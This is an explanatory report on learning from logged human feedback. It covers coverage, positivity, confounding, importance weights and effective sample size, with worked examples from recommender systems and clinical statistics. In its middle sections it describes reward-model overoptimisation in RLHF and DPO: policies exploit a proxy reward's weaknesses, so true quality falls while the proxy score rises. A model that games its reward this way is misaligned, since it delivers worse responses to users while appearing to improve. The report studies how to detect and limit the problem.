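# Acting cautiously when logged human feedback poorly covers what a policy will do

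## What does a log of human feedback record, and what does it leave out?

Learning from logged human feedback means building or judging a decision-making system using a fixed record of what an earlier system did and how people responded. A streaming service keeps such a record when it stores which playlist it put on each listener's home page and whether the listener played it. The company behind a writing assistant keeps one when it stores each draft with the user's final version. Engineers can use these records to learn something about a new system before anyone uses it. But a new system worth building will do some things that the old one did rarely or never, and the record holds little or no feedback on those. Clinical statisticians have worked on this problem for decades. Builders of recommender systems have also faced it, and more recently so have people who train language models on human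 preferences.

### Policies, propensities and missing outcomes

Douglas, Persson and Provost (2026), in *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation*, set out the usual terms with the streaming example. The context is the user and the circumstances of the visit. The action is the item that the service recommends, and the reward is 1 if the user streams it and 0 if not. A policy is a rule that gives, for each context, an action or a probability for each action. The logging policy is the one, human or machine, that chose the actions in the record, and an action's propensity is the probability that the logging policy took it in a given context. The value of a policy is the average reward it would earn if it were in charge:

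V(π) = average over contexts x of Σₐ π(a | x) · μ(a, x)

Here π(a | x) is the probability that policy π takes action a in context x, and μ(a, x) is the average reward of that action in that context.

Language models fit this scheme if we treat the prompt as the context and the whole response as the action. *Off-Policy Evaluation from Logged Human Feedback* (Bhargava, Jain and colleagues, 2024) uses this framing to study whether human feedback on one model's responses can be used to evaluate another model without collecting new feedback. The paper defines a model's value as the probability that the response the model puts first is also the one people like best.

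Computing V(π) requires μ for every action that π might take, but the log has a reward only for the action that the logging policy took. For text, this is a small share of the possibilities, as Kreutzer, Riezler and Lawrence (2020) point out in *Offline Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback in Real-World Sequence-to-Sequence Tasks*. A user of a translation service reacts to the one translation on the screen, but with a vocabulary of 30,000 word pieces and outputs of up to 100 pieces, the system could have produced any of 30,000¹⁰⁰ others. Epidemiologists face the same problem with counterfactuals, which are outcomes under circumstances that did not occur. Nobody can both take and leave the umbrella on the same occasion, as Igelström, Craig and colleagues (2022) put it in *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data*, so researchers estimate averages over groups instead.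 An estimate for an action not taken always relies on similar contexts in which the logging policy did take that action, or on a model that extends what people said about other actions.

How useful a log is for evaluating a new policy depends on the logging policy at least as much as on the size of the log. Douglas and colleagues simulated a catalogue of 10,000 items and a new policy that spreads its recommendations over the ten best. A logging policy that concentrated on ten promising items gave as accurate an estimate from 1,000 records as a uniformly random one did from 100,000. Many commercial systems don't randomise at all. *Beyond IPS* (2026), for instance, studies advertising systems whose policies pick a single action in each context and whose logs contain no propensities.

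### What people's reactions reveal

A rating places a single response on a scale, so a learner can tell a good response from a passable one, whereas a preference between two responses records only their order, and both may be bad. Kreutzer and colleagues describe a machine translation experiment in which raters agreed more closely on five-point ratings than on pairwise choices. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, was 0.51 for the ratings and 0.39 for the pairs. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) gives the more common view, that people generally find comparisons easier to supply, with less bias and inconsistency. The translation result may differ because two translations often vary by only a few words, which makes the choice between them close to arbitrary. Comparisons may well do better where the candidates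 differ more.

An edit carries more, since the user also supplies another response. Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues (2026), in *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits*, show that one can read the same edit in several ways: as an example to imitate, as a preference for the edited text over the original, or as a cost that grows with the amount of rewriting. The readings can come apart. A user in a hurry may repair the worst sentence and leave the rest, and then a model that imitates the result copies the remaining flaws, while it is still true that the user preferred the new version to the old. (Whether edits also show a learner actions that the logging policy would hardly ever have taken is a separate matter.)

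In an override or takeover, a person stops the system or does the job in its place. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, treat any human reaction as a choice from a set of options, even if nobody listed them. Someone who switches a robot off could have done nothing, so switching it off amounts to choosing what the robot had done so far, followed by standing still, over what it was about to do.

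*Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (Larian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) puts comparisons, corrections and emergency stops into this common form and measures, in a small simulated world, how far each narrows down what the person wants. Five full demonstrations of the task narrowed it down more than five pieces of any other kind of feedback tested, and five emergency stops narrowed it down least. With unlimited feedback, comparisons narrowed it down most, because they can rank any two courses of behaviour, and emergency stops were still last.

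Such analyses assume that people choose more or less rationally, but real takeovers are less reliable. In *Q-OIL* (2026), eight people with experience of remote control supervised a simulated robot on three tasks and stepped in when they thought it was failing. Depending on the participant, the human's action was better than the robot's in only 51.8 to 69.9 per cent of corrections. Delay may be part of the reason. *Improving Driver Satisfaction with a Driving Function Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (2026) notes that people using driver assistance react late, and that the path they steer back to safety passes through states the system should not learn. Incomplete records add to the problem. *Physical AI* (2026) recommends that takeover logs record the action the policy proposed separately from the action the machine executed, and mark who was in control at each moment. Otherwise, a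 task that a robot finished after human help is recorded as the robot's own success.

Most responses in any log receive no explicit feedback. In *Reading Between the Lines*, Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025) examined about 36,000 turns of conversation between 372 Google developers and a coding assistant. Developers gave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on roughly 200 of them, or 0.6 per cent. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that users of Meta's chatbot gave a heart-shaped "Love" reaction to about 0.1 per cent of its messages.

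Whoever builds the dataset largely decides what a user's silence means. Misra and colleagues treat a reply that the user left alone as an "empty edit", which gets the best possible score. The driving study describes a similar convention, under which any stretch without a takeover counts as good enough. Han and colleagues do the opposite and label a message without a heart 0, the same as a bad one. An answer that a user finds adequate but doesn't react to is therefore a success under the first convention and a failure under the second. Both conventions are defensible, but the first roughly measures whether users tolerated a reply, and the second whether they were delighted by it.

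A log that treats unedited responses as accepted will also count some faulty ones as successes, because users often complain in their next message instead of editing the reply or pressing a button. In the study by Nam and colleagues, an automatic classifier marked about 7 per cent of turns as negative in tone and 1 per cent as positive. Such complaints can help fix the response. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) reports an experiment in which two models revised faulty responses from real conversations, with and without the user's complaint. The larger model fixed the problem in 89 per cent of cases with the complaint and 70 per cent without it, and the smaller model in 53 and 26 per cent. The scoring was automatic and agreed only weakly with human annotators on this material, so the exact size of these effects is uncertain.

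### From preferences to a trained model

To learn from preferences one needs a link between an unseen quality score and the choices people make. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives each response y to a prompt x a reward r(x, y) and sets

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))))

The right-hand side is the logistic function of the difference in reward. If the two rewards are equal, each response wins half the time. A response whose reward is higher by 1 wins 73 per cent of the time, and one whose reward is higher by 2 wins 88 per cent of the time. Fitting a reward model means finding the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that such data can identify only differences in reward. Adding 10 to the reward of every response to a prompt leaves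 all the probabilities unchanged. The fitted scores therefore have no natural zero, and a high score does not by itself mean that people would find the response acceptable.

Preference fine-tuning of a language model, as *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lays it out, starts with supervised training on example responses. The developers then collect human preferences between pairs of responses and fit a reward model to them. In the last stage they train the language model to maximise

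average reward − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the trained policy π has moved from a reference model π_ref, and β sets the price of moving. The reference is typically the model that came out of the supervised stage. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) reaches the same objective by a shorter road. The policy that maximises the expression above has a known formula in terms of the reward; turned round, the formula expresses the reward in terms of the policy, so one can fit the policy to the preferences directly and skip the separate reward model.

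A fitted reward model scores any text, including text unlike any that humans compared. Liu and colleagues give this as a reason for the KL penalty, because without the penalty the policy may drift away from the supervised model and exploit the reward model's weaknesses.

### Thin coverage, no coverage and confounding

Coverage is how well the log represents the actions that a candidate policy would take. It can be thin, with only a few records of some action, or missing. The related statistical assumption is positivity, which requires that every action of interest had a probability above zero in every relevant context. Igelström and colleagues distinguish structural from random violations of this assumption. In a structural violation, the action could not have occurred, as when doctors never prescribe a drug to patients with a certain contraindication. In a random violation, the action could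 have occurred but is absent from the sample by chance.

A longer log will eventually contain enough cases of an action that the logging policy takes once in a thousand times, but no log from that policy will contain an action it never takes. *Cross-Domain Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning for Contextual Bandits* (2026) states that existing methods cannot evaluate such actions, which include items new to a catalogue.

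Feedback is confounded when a factor missing from the log affects both the action and the outcome, so that the action gets credit or blame for the factor's effect. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2025) gives the example of medical experts who use a chatbot. They ask about niche topics, receive answers full of jargon, and like those answers. A learner that doesn't know who was asking may infer that people in general like jargon, and more data of the same kind only reinforces the mistake. Unlike thin coverage, which shows up in a count of the records, a confounder may leave no trace in the log. Randomising actions with known propensities rules out confounding.

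Kobalczyk and van der Schaar also ran an experiment with thin coverage but no confounding. They used a fixed formula to score responses on truthfulness and instruction-following, and built training sets in which the two qualities were more or less correlated. At a correlation of 0.9, the training data held few responses that were truthful but didn't follow instructions, or the reverse. On new examples from the same source as the training data, the reward model's accuracy was only slightly lower than with no correlation, at 67.6 per cent against 69.3. On examples where the two qualities diverged, it fell from 64.5 to 57.8 per cent. A developer who tested only on held-out data from the same source would have seen only the smaller drop.

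In practice the faults tend to occur together. In a second experiment, some labellers judged helpfulness and others harmlessness, and each group mostly wrote prompts to match its aim. When every prompt matched its labeller's aim, all three reward models tested dropped to just below 55 per cent accuracy on mismatched cases, such as a helpfulness judgement on a prompt meant to elicit harm. The models were given each labeller's aim as an input, but they had no mismatched examples to learn from.

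### An example with three replies

A small case makes the problem of thin coverage concrete. For one kind of request, an assistant had three types of reply, A, B and C. It picked among them at random, with propensities of 0.90, 0.096 and 0.004, and paid no attention to who was asking, so confounding does not come into it. "Accepted" means that the user left the reply uncorrected, with all the doubts about silence that this involves. After 1,000 requests the log looked like this:

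| Reply | Times used | Times accepted | Acceptance rate in the log | True acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 900 | 630 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| B | 96 | 72 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| C | 4 | 4 | 1.00 | 0.40 |

The learner does not have the data in the last column. It has the log, in which users accepted 706 of 1,000 replies, and it must choose a new policy for the same kind of request. Which reply should that policy use, based only on the first four columns?

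## How do poorly covered regions mislead a learner, and how can they be found?

A learner that chooses replies by their logged acceptance rates will use reply C every time, because users accepted it all four times it was shown. Users will then accept 40 per cent of the new assistant's replies, down from about 70 per cent for the old one. The right choice was B, which has a true acceptance rate of 75 per cent.

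### Why the highest estimate favours noise

C had a lucky run, though not an extraordinary one. If its true acceptance rate is 0.40, the chance that four users in a row accept it is 0.4⁴, or about 0.026. A developer who had chosen C in advance could take this record fairly seriously. But the learner searched all the replies for the highest rate, and a real assistant has many rare replies. If 50 of them each had a true rate of 0.40 and four uses in the log, the chance that at least one had a perfect record would be 1 − (1 − 0.4⁴)⁵⁰, or about 73 per cent. With 200, it would be over 99 per cent.

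Replies with a long record rarely mislead in this way. The standard error of an acceptance rate is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the true rate and n is the number of uses. For a true rate of 0.40, it is 0.24 after four uses and 0.016 after 900. The estimate for a reply used 900 times would have to be more than 20 standard errors above its true rate to overtake B's. A search for the highest estimate therefore tends to pick actions that the old policy seldom took. In practice, there may have been good reason for the old policy to avoid them, in which case they are worse on average as well as more noisily estimated.

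How much of an apparent lead should one believe? Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give a formula for a simple case. Let X be the true quality of an action, normally distributed, and let the estimate X̂ be X plus independent normal noise Z that averages zero. Then

E[X | X̂ = x̂] = E[X] + (x̂ − E[X]) · Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z))

Suppose the true acceptance rates of rare replies average 0.50, with a standard deviation of 0.10. Their variance is 0.01, and four uses add noise with a variance of about 0.06, so only a seventh of any apparent lead is real. For a reply with a perfect record, one should expect a true rate of about 0.57. After 900 uses, 97 per cent of the lead would be real. (Acceptance rates are not normally distributed, but the approximation is good enough here.)

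### Why held-out data give little warning

This looks like ordinary overfitting, which Gao and colleagues treat as a special case of the same problem, where the misleading measure is the score on a finite sample. The usual remedy is to test on data the learner has not seen. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (Jiang and Xie, 2025) explains why this works so well for models such as image classifiers. With n fresh images, the measured error rate is within √(log(2/δ)/(2n)) of the true rate with probability at least 1 − δ, whichever classifier is tested.

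That guarantee assumes that the test images resemble the ones the classifier will be used on. A new policy changes which replies a reward model has to score. For example, a reward model might predict every reply's acceptance rate correctly except C's, which it puts at 1.00 instead of 0.40. Its squared error on C is 0.36. But C makes up only 0.4 per cent of fresh records from the old assistant, so it adds 0.0014 to the average squared error on held-out data, and few developers would notice. Once a policy uses C every time, the average squared error is 0.36, or 250 times as large.

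Overoptimisation is a fall in true quality while the score from a learned reward keeps rising. In *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025) distinguish it from overfitting. They describe it as a causal or counterfactual phenomenon because the learner cannot directly evaluate actions that the data do not cover.

### Overoptimisation in language models

Gao and colleagues made the classic measurements in 2022, using models of the GPT-3 generation. Enough human labels would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead and treated its "gold" score as the true quality of a response. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, set 10 per cent aside for validation, and trained smaller proxy reward models, of 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the rest. They then optimised a language model against each proxy by two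 methods. Best-of-n sampling generates n responses from the language model and keeps the one the proxy scores highest. Reinforcement learning changes the language model itself.

In both cases the gold score first rose and then fell, while the proxy score went on rising. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the gold score R followed these curves:

best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

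reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

Here α sets the early gain and β sets how fast that gain erodes. With best-of-n, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β), and further optimisation lowers it. The researchers chose the form of the best-of-n curve from data up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

More comparisons gave better gold scores, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 did hardly better than chance. Using four times as many comparisons improved the gold score substantially, while training four times on the same comparisons made no difference.

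Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to the policy leaving the region that the proxy's training data covered. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the proxy learns to reward length, and the policy keeps lengthening its answers well past the point where this helps. The simple noise in the formula above can't explain the fall, because under that formula the expected true quality always rises with the estimate, only more slowly. But the formula assumes that the noise is equally large for every action. In the three-reply example the noise differed between actions, and selection alone was enough to make the assistant worse.

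The experiment measured how far a proxy departs from the gold model's labels, so it leaves out any error in real labels, which may not match what people want.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found much the same curve for DPO and related methods, which have no separate reward model to exploit. It fitted the reinforcement-learning formula to these methods, using GPT-4's verdicts in place of the gold score. A quadratic in d fitted about equally well, so the precise shape is less certain than the rise and fall.

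Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how the possible gain depends on the number of comparisons, which the 2022 study had left without a clear formula. They treat the responses as independent draws from a normal distribution of quality with standard deviation σ. Let M be the number of comparisons, K the KL divergence that the policy may spend, and p the share of all responses that suit a given prompt. Then

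gain ≤ σ √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

The part with M reflects limited coverage. M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, and the learner knows only the average for any others. So it can do no better than find the best of roughly 2pM relevant candidates. The best of m normal draws lies about σ√(2 log m) above the mean, so this ceiling rises slowly with more feedback. With p = 1, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises it by only 37 per cent.

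Their experiments covered that range, with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. For the smallest proxy, √(log M) explained 99.2 per cent of the variation in the peak gain, against 80.3 per cent for √M and 57.1 per cent for M itself. Plain log M did almost as well, at 99.0 per cent, but √(log M) fitted the larger proxies better. The fit is a little surprising because real reward models generalise from one response to another, which the theory does not account for. The result suggests that the distance a policy is allowed to move from its starting point should grow only as fast as the logarithm of the number of comparisons. The labels again came from a model, so it is still unknown whether the law holds for human preferences.

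### Measuring coverage before trusting an estimate

A developer can measure how well a log covers a new policy without looking at outcomes. The measurement is based on the importance weight, which is the new policy's probability of a logged action divided by the action's propensity. For a policy that always uses C, each logged use of C has a weight of 1/0.004 = 250, so one record represents 250 requests. All other records have a weight of zero.

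The effective sample size is the number of equally weighted records that would carry about as much information as the weighted log. The standard formula, which goes back to the statistician Leslie Kish in 1965, is

ESS = (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ²

For "always C" this is 1,000² / (4 · 250²) = 4.

Huang and colleagues define the coverage coefficient as the average importance weight under the new policy. A value of 1 means the new policy behaves exactly like the old one. The average weight under the new policy equals the average squared weight under the old policy, so the effective sample size is roughly the number of records divided by the coverage coefficient.

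| New policy | Largest weight | Coverage coefficient | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | 1.1 | 1.1 | 900 |
| Always B | 10.4 | 10.4 | 96 |
| Always C | 250 | 250 | 4 |
| C for 5% of requests, A for the rest | 12.5 | 1.6 | 614 |

The effective sample size of 614 in the last row is large enough for estimating the average acceptance rate, since C affects only one request in 20. But everything the developer knows about C comes from four records. If C did serious damage once in 50 uses, those records would probably not show it. *Rethinking the Effective Sample Size* (Elvira, Martino and Robert, 2018) points out that the formula ignores the outcome, so the same weighted records may estimate one quantity well and another very badly. It also notes that the formula never gives a value below 1, even when the estimate has infinite variance. *Pareto Smoothed Importance Sampling*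 (2015) offers a partial check, which is to estimate how heavy the upper tail of the weights is and to distrust the effective sample size when the tail index exceeds 1/2.

Actions that are absent from the log cause a worse failure. Suppose the new policy uses A half the time and otherwise a fourth reply, D, which the old assistant never gave. The 900 records of A all get the same weight and the others get zero, so the formula returns 900, although the log contains nothing about half of what the policy would do. The true coverage coefficient is infinite. The problem can be detected from the average weight, which should be close to 1 but is 0.5 here.

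For logs without propensities, Steier (2025), in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, suggests training a classifier to tell logged actions from those of the new policy. If the classifier is trained on equal numbers of both and gives an action a 0.99 probability of coming from the new policy, the action's estimated weight is 0.99/0.01, or 99. Steier would hold back a policy if the effective sample size is below 200 or the 99th percentile of the weights is above 30. A similar limit applies to leverage, a measure of how unusual a record's features are within the log. In a worked example on a small grid, 5,000 episodes of random behaviour give a trained policy an effective sample size of only 74.

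Steier presents these limits only as starting points, and the table shows why. "Always B" fails the test with 96 effective records, yet its standard error of 0.044 would be small enough to rule out a disaster. It is too large to show that B beats A, because the two differ by only 0.05.

Using a regression instead of weights does not avoid the problem. *On the implied weights of linear regression for causal inference* (2021) shows that fitting a regression is equivalent to weighting the records. In one of the paper's examples, the treated group kept 98 per cent of its effective sample size and the control group only 48 per cent.

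### Covering one good policy or all of them

How much coverage a learner needs depends on how it chooses a policy. If it takes the candidate with the highest estimate, overestimating any one candidate can make it choose a worse policy. It therefore needs all-policy coverage, which means the log must cover every policy it might choose. Jiang and Xie give an error bound for such a learner that grows with √(C/n), where n is the number of records and C is the largest coverage coefficient among the candidates. In the three-reply example, √(C/n) is √(250/1,000), or 0.50.

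Single-policy coverage requires only that the log cover one good policy. For "always B", the same expression gives √(10.4/1,000), or 0.10. Both figures leave out constants and logarithmic factors, so only the comparison means much. A learner that needs all-policy coverage would require about 24 times as many records for the same guarantee. Pessimistic methods, which lower each estimate according to its uncertainty before comparing them, can work with single-policy coverage. Huang and colleagues point out that these methods are also guaranteed never to do much worse than the old policy, which the log always covers.

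No logging policy can achieve all-policy coverage when there are many actions. Propensities sum to 1, so among k actions at least one has a propensity of 1/k or less. The policy that always takes that action has a coverage coefficient of at least k. If each action is a sequence of 20 choices between two options, k is over a million.

### Can a log cover text?

A language model writes one token, or word piece, at a time, and the probability of a response is the product of its tokens' probabilities. The importance weight is therefore a product too. If the new model gives each token of a 200-token response a probability 5 per cent higher than the old model did, the response's weight is 1.05²⁰⁰, or about 17,000. At half a per cent per token, the weight would be 2.7. Jiang and Xie call this growth the curse of horizon. Over H steps, weighting stays manageable only for policies whose probabilities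 differ from the old ones by a factor of about 1 + 1/H at each step.

KL divergence makes such distances look small because it averages the logarithm of the weight. The coverage coefficient is always at least e raised to the KL divergence. Best-of-60,000 sampling in the 2022 experiments had a KL divergence of only about 10, but its coverage coefficient is about 30,000 if no responses tie. Under that condition, the coefficient for best-of-n sampling is n²/(2n − 1).

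A log can contain the necessary information even when a weight is huge. Jiang and Xie describe a process with one state and two actions, where a random policy chooses between the actions at every step. A modest log is enough to estimate quite precisely what each action earns. Yet the weight for a policy that always takes the same action doubles at each step, because weighting treats every sequence as a separate thing to learn about. Similarly, whether a log can cover text depends on whether quality is a property of whole texts or of something simpler.

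To guard against confounding, statisticians record whatever might have influenced both the action and the outcome. *Overlap in observational studies with high-dimensional covariates* (D'Amour, Ding and colleagues, 2017) shows that the more they record, the better the action can be predicted from the records, and the fewer contexts remain in which both actions were real possibilities.

Strict overlap means that each of two actions has a probability of at least η in every context. If η = 0.1 and each action makes up half the records, the KL divergence between the contexts recorded with one action and those recorded with the other cannot exceed (1 − 2η) · log((1 − η)/η), or about 1.76, however many variables the contexts contain. But divergence accumulates over variables. If each new variable added 0.01, strict overlap would fail by the 176th.

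The argument also gives a way to find poor overlap, which is to test how accurately a classifier can predict the action from the context. Under strict overlap with η = 0.1, no classifier can be more than 90 per cent accurate. If one reaches 99 per cent, at most a tenth of the contexts can give both actions a probability of 0.1 or more. Keeping only those contexts would discard at least 90 per cent of the data.

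D'Amour and colleagues suggest that the problem can be avoided when the old policy responded only to a small summary of the context, such as a few variables or a hidden category. Overlap in the summary then guarantees overlap in the full context. But the analyst must also believe that the summary captures every confounder, an assumption that may be hard to defend.

### Covering features instead of texts

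Kobalczyk and van der Schaar apply a similar idea to the responses themselves. They start from three standard assumptions of causal inference. The first is that there is no confounding. The second, consistency, is that the recorded choice is the one this person would make between these two responses. The third, positivity, means for preference data that every combination of a prompt and two responses could have occurred.

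Positivity is of little use when applied to literal texts. A language model normally gives every string some probability above zero, so the assumption may hold formally, but any log contains only a tiny fraction of the possible strings. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar therefore replace it with two assumptions about latent features, which are unlabelled properties of the text such as its truthfulness, tone or length. Latent sufficiency holds if the reward depends on the text only through these features. Latent positivity holds if every combination of feature values, for the prompt and both responses, has a probability above zero. Given these assumptions, the average preference between two unseen responses equals the average preference among logged pairs with the same features.

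What makes a response good can depend on the prompt's features. A summary, for example, should be more concise than a short story, so a reward model that pooled the two would score both wrongly.

Latent positivity is much easier to satisfy than literal positivity, but features are often correlated. For example, complete answers are seldom brief, and questions about work tend to get formal replies. In the experiment with truthfulness and instruction-following, even moderate correlations reduced accuracy on examples where the two diverged, by 2.5 percentage points at a correlation of 0.3 and by 4.8 at 0.6. The correlation in the full dataset that the training sets were drawn from is 0.63, so a developer who trained on it unmodified should expect to lose about 5 points. Every combination could still occur, so in principle enough extra data would restore the lost accuracy.

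A learner needs less coverage if the reward is a weighted sum of known features, because it can estimate the effect of each feature separately and add them up for a combination it has never seen. Jiang and Xie show that for linear models the log need only vary in each direction of feature space that the new policy uses, and such coverage can be good even where the importance weights are infinite. However, this requires a stronger assumption about the reward. If truthfulness matters far more in answers that follow the instructions, for example, adding up separate effects will mislead the learner.

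Confounding increases what the log must contain. In the case of the medical experts who like jargon, the log must record who is an expert and also include some experts who received plain answers and some other users who received technical ones. Otherwise the learner cannot separate the group's taste from the effect of the style. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar tested whether a better network design could make up for such gaps, using labellers who judged either helpfulness or harmlessness. One design gave each aim its own output on top of a shared representation of the text. Another also trained that representation to remove information about which aim the labeller had. Both did better than the basic model on mismatched cases when the training data included some, and the second design helped most when such cases were scarce.

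Latent sufficiency is the harder assumption to check, because the learner has to discover the features and may end up with ones that are too coarse. Suppose a model treats B and C as the same kind of reply because both are short. The log now holds 100 short replies, of which users accepted 76. The effective sample size for "always C" rises from 4 to 100 and the coverage coefficient falls from 250 to 10, but the estimated acceptance rate for C is 0.76 when the true rate is 0.40. Merging actions can never worsen the measured coverage, so good coverage may only reflect coarse features. The developer could check whether users treat B and C differently, but four records of C are too few to tell. Even if users accepted C as often as B, they would accept all four C replies 32 per cent of the time.

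## What do clinical statisticians do when some patients almost never receive a treatment?

Patient records are a log of doctors' decisions. Doctors give a drug mostly to patients they expect to benefit, and hardly ever to those they think it would harm. Statisticians estimate how well the drug works by comparing treated and untreated patients with similar characteristics, but for some kinds of patient, one of those groups has few or no patients.

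Most of this work concerns a choice between two options, such as treatment and no treatment, and e(x) is the propensity of treatment among patients with characteristics x. The usual target is the average treatment effect, the average outcome if everyone got the treatment minus the average outcome if nobody did. Positivity requires e(x) to lie strictly between 0 and 1 for every kind of patient. Bonvini, McClean and colleagues (2021), in *Incremental causal effects*, point out that the average treatment effect compares two extreme scenarios, and that this comparison may not be worth estimating if some patients could never get the treatment or could never avoid it.

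### Gaps in stroke and multiple sclerosis records

*Conducting descriptive epidemiology and causal inference studies using observational data* (Churilov, Hayward and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of each kind of violation from stroke medicine. Thrombolysis uses a drug to dissolve the clot that caused the stroke. The violation is structural for patients who arrive more than 24 hours after the stroke, because current guidelines generally make them ineligible for thrombolysis. A random violation would be a registry that happens to contain no patients aged 70 to 73 who had a thrombectomy, in which a surgeon removes the clot through a catheter. Patients of that age could have had the procedure, and the registry includes younger and older patients who did.

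The age gap is fairly harmless because an analyst can interpolate from patients on both sides of it. Outcomes are unlikely to change abruptly at 70 and change back at 74. If the registry had no thrombectomy patients under 56, there would be data on only one side, and Churilov and colleagues think it is better to restrict the study to older patients. They warn that ignoring a structural gap can produce a meaningless estimate. Telling whether a gap is structural takes medical judgement, since an empty cell in a table looks the same either way.

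*Impact of methodological choices in comparative effectiveness studies* (Lefort, Sharmin and colleagues, 2022) combined three registries to compare two multiple sclerosis drugs, natalizumab and fingolimod. Fingolimod only became available in 2011, and the main analysis avoided this structural gap by using only the 5,148 patients who started either drug from that year on. Patients on natalizumab did better on relapses and on improvement in disability, and there was no clear difference in worsening disability. The choice between matching similar patients and weighting them made little difference to most conclusions.

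The researchers then deliberately violated positivity by adding patients who had started treatment earlier, which brought the total to 7,118. Nearly nine in ten of the added patients were on natalizumab. They estimated the ratio of relapse rates, natalizumab to fingolimod, counting all patients under the drug they had started on. Matching gave a ratio of 1.49, which would mean 49 per cent more relapses on natalizumab, while weighting gave 0.92, or 8 per cent fewer. Both confidence intervals excluded 1. The violation may not explain the whole gap, because this outcome was already among the less stable ones in the main analysis, and matching and weighting estimate slightly different averages. But of all the methodological choices Lefort and colleagues varied, violating positivity affected the results most.

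Leaving out the earlier patients had almost no downside in this case. It made the study more reliable and also more relevant to doctors, who are choosing drugs for patients today rather than in 2009. Deciding whether to exclude patients is harder when those who almost never receive a treatment are ones that doctors will keep seeing.

### Dropping patients with extreme propensities

Suppose a hospital has records of 1,000 patients with the same disease, 100 of whom are frail. Doctors treated only two of the frail patients but half of the others.

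| Patients | Number | Propensity | Recovery with treatment | Recovery without | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 900 | 0.50 | 70% | 60% | +10 points |
| Frail | 100 | 0.02 | 30% | 50% | −20 points |

The average treatment effect is 0.9 · 10 − 0.1 · 20, or +7 points. The estimates below are what each method would give with unlimited records in the same proportions, so they contain no sampling error.

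With only 1,000 records, luck matters a great deal. If outcomes are equally noisy for everyone, with variance σ², the variance of a good estimate from N patients is about

(σ² / N) · average of 1 / (e(x)(1 − e(x)))

The fraction is 4 for an ordinary patient and 51 for a frail one, so the frail tenth of patients accounts for more than half of the variance. Leaving them out reduces N to 900 but lowers the average fraction from 8.7 to 4, so the variance falls by about half.

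This is the argument for trimming, which means dropping patients whose propensity is close to 0 or 1. *Dealing with limited overlap in estimation of average treatment effects* (Crump, Hotz and colleagues, 2009) gives the usual rule of thumb, which is to keep only patients with estimated propensities between 0.1 and 0.9. The best cut-off varies by study, because keeping a patient with propensity e lowers the variance only if 1 / (e(1 − e)) is less than twice its average among the patients kept. At a propensity of 0.1 this value is 11.1, so the rule of thumb is optimal when the average is about 5.6. Because the rule uses only propensities, analysts can apply it before they look at any outcomes and so can't choose a cut-off that favours the result they want.

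Trimming can remove most of a dataset. *Moving the Goalposts* (2006), an earlier version of the same work, applied the method to a well-known dataset on job training, where most of the untrained workers were very different from the trainees. The best cut-off removed 2,363 of 2,675 people, and the variance fell by a factor of 160,000. A reduction that large mostly shows that nobody could have estimated the effect for the full sample.

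Trimming changes the population that the estimate describes. In the hospital example, the trimmed estimate of +10 points is correct for ordinary patients, but anyone who applies it to all patients will overstate the benefit and recommend the treatment to people it harms. Crump and colleagues acknowledge that the trimmed group need not be of interest in itself. They suggest that the method suits studies of whether a drug harms or benefits at least some patients. That seems right only if the harm falls on patients whom doctors sometimes treat, and in the example it falls entirely on patients whom trimming removes.

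Trimming also makes it hard to say who the remaining patients are. Analysts normally have to estimate propensities, so the group that remains depends on the sample and the model they used. Bonvini and colleagues note that defining the group by the true propensities would remove this dependence, but the sharp cut-off would then make the effect hard to estimate accurately without further assumptions.

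### Changing the weights

Inverse-propensity weighting gives each treated patient a weight of 1/e and each untreated patient a weight of 1/(1 − e). Each treated frail patient in the example therefore stands in for 50 people. Truncation sets an upper limit on the weights:

w = min(1/e, c) for treated patients, and w = min(1/(1 − e), c) for untreated ones

*Causal inference using observational intensive care unit data* (Smit, Krijthe and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 79 studies of treatments that doctors adjust over time. Forty-three of the studies used inverse-propensity weights, and 11 of those truncated the weights.

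Unlike trimming, truncation keeps every patient in the analysis, but its result is harder to interpret. With weights limited to 10, the treated side of the example represents 900 ordinary patients and 20 frail ones, while the untreated side still represents 900 and 100. The estimate therefore compares two different mixtures of patients. After each side is divided by its total weight, the estimate is +10.1 points, which is larger than the effect in either group and so cannot be an average effect for any population.

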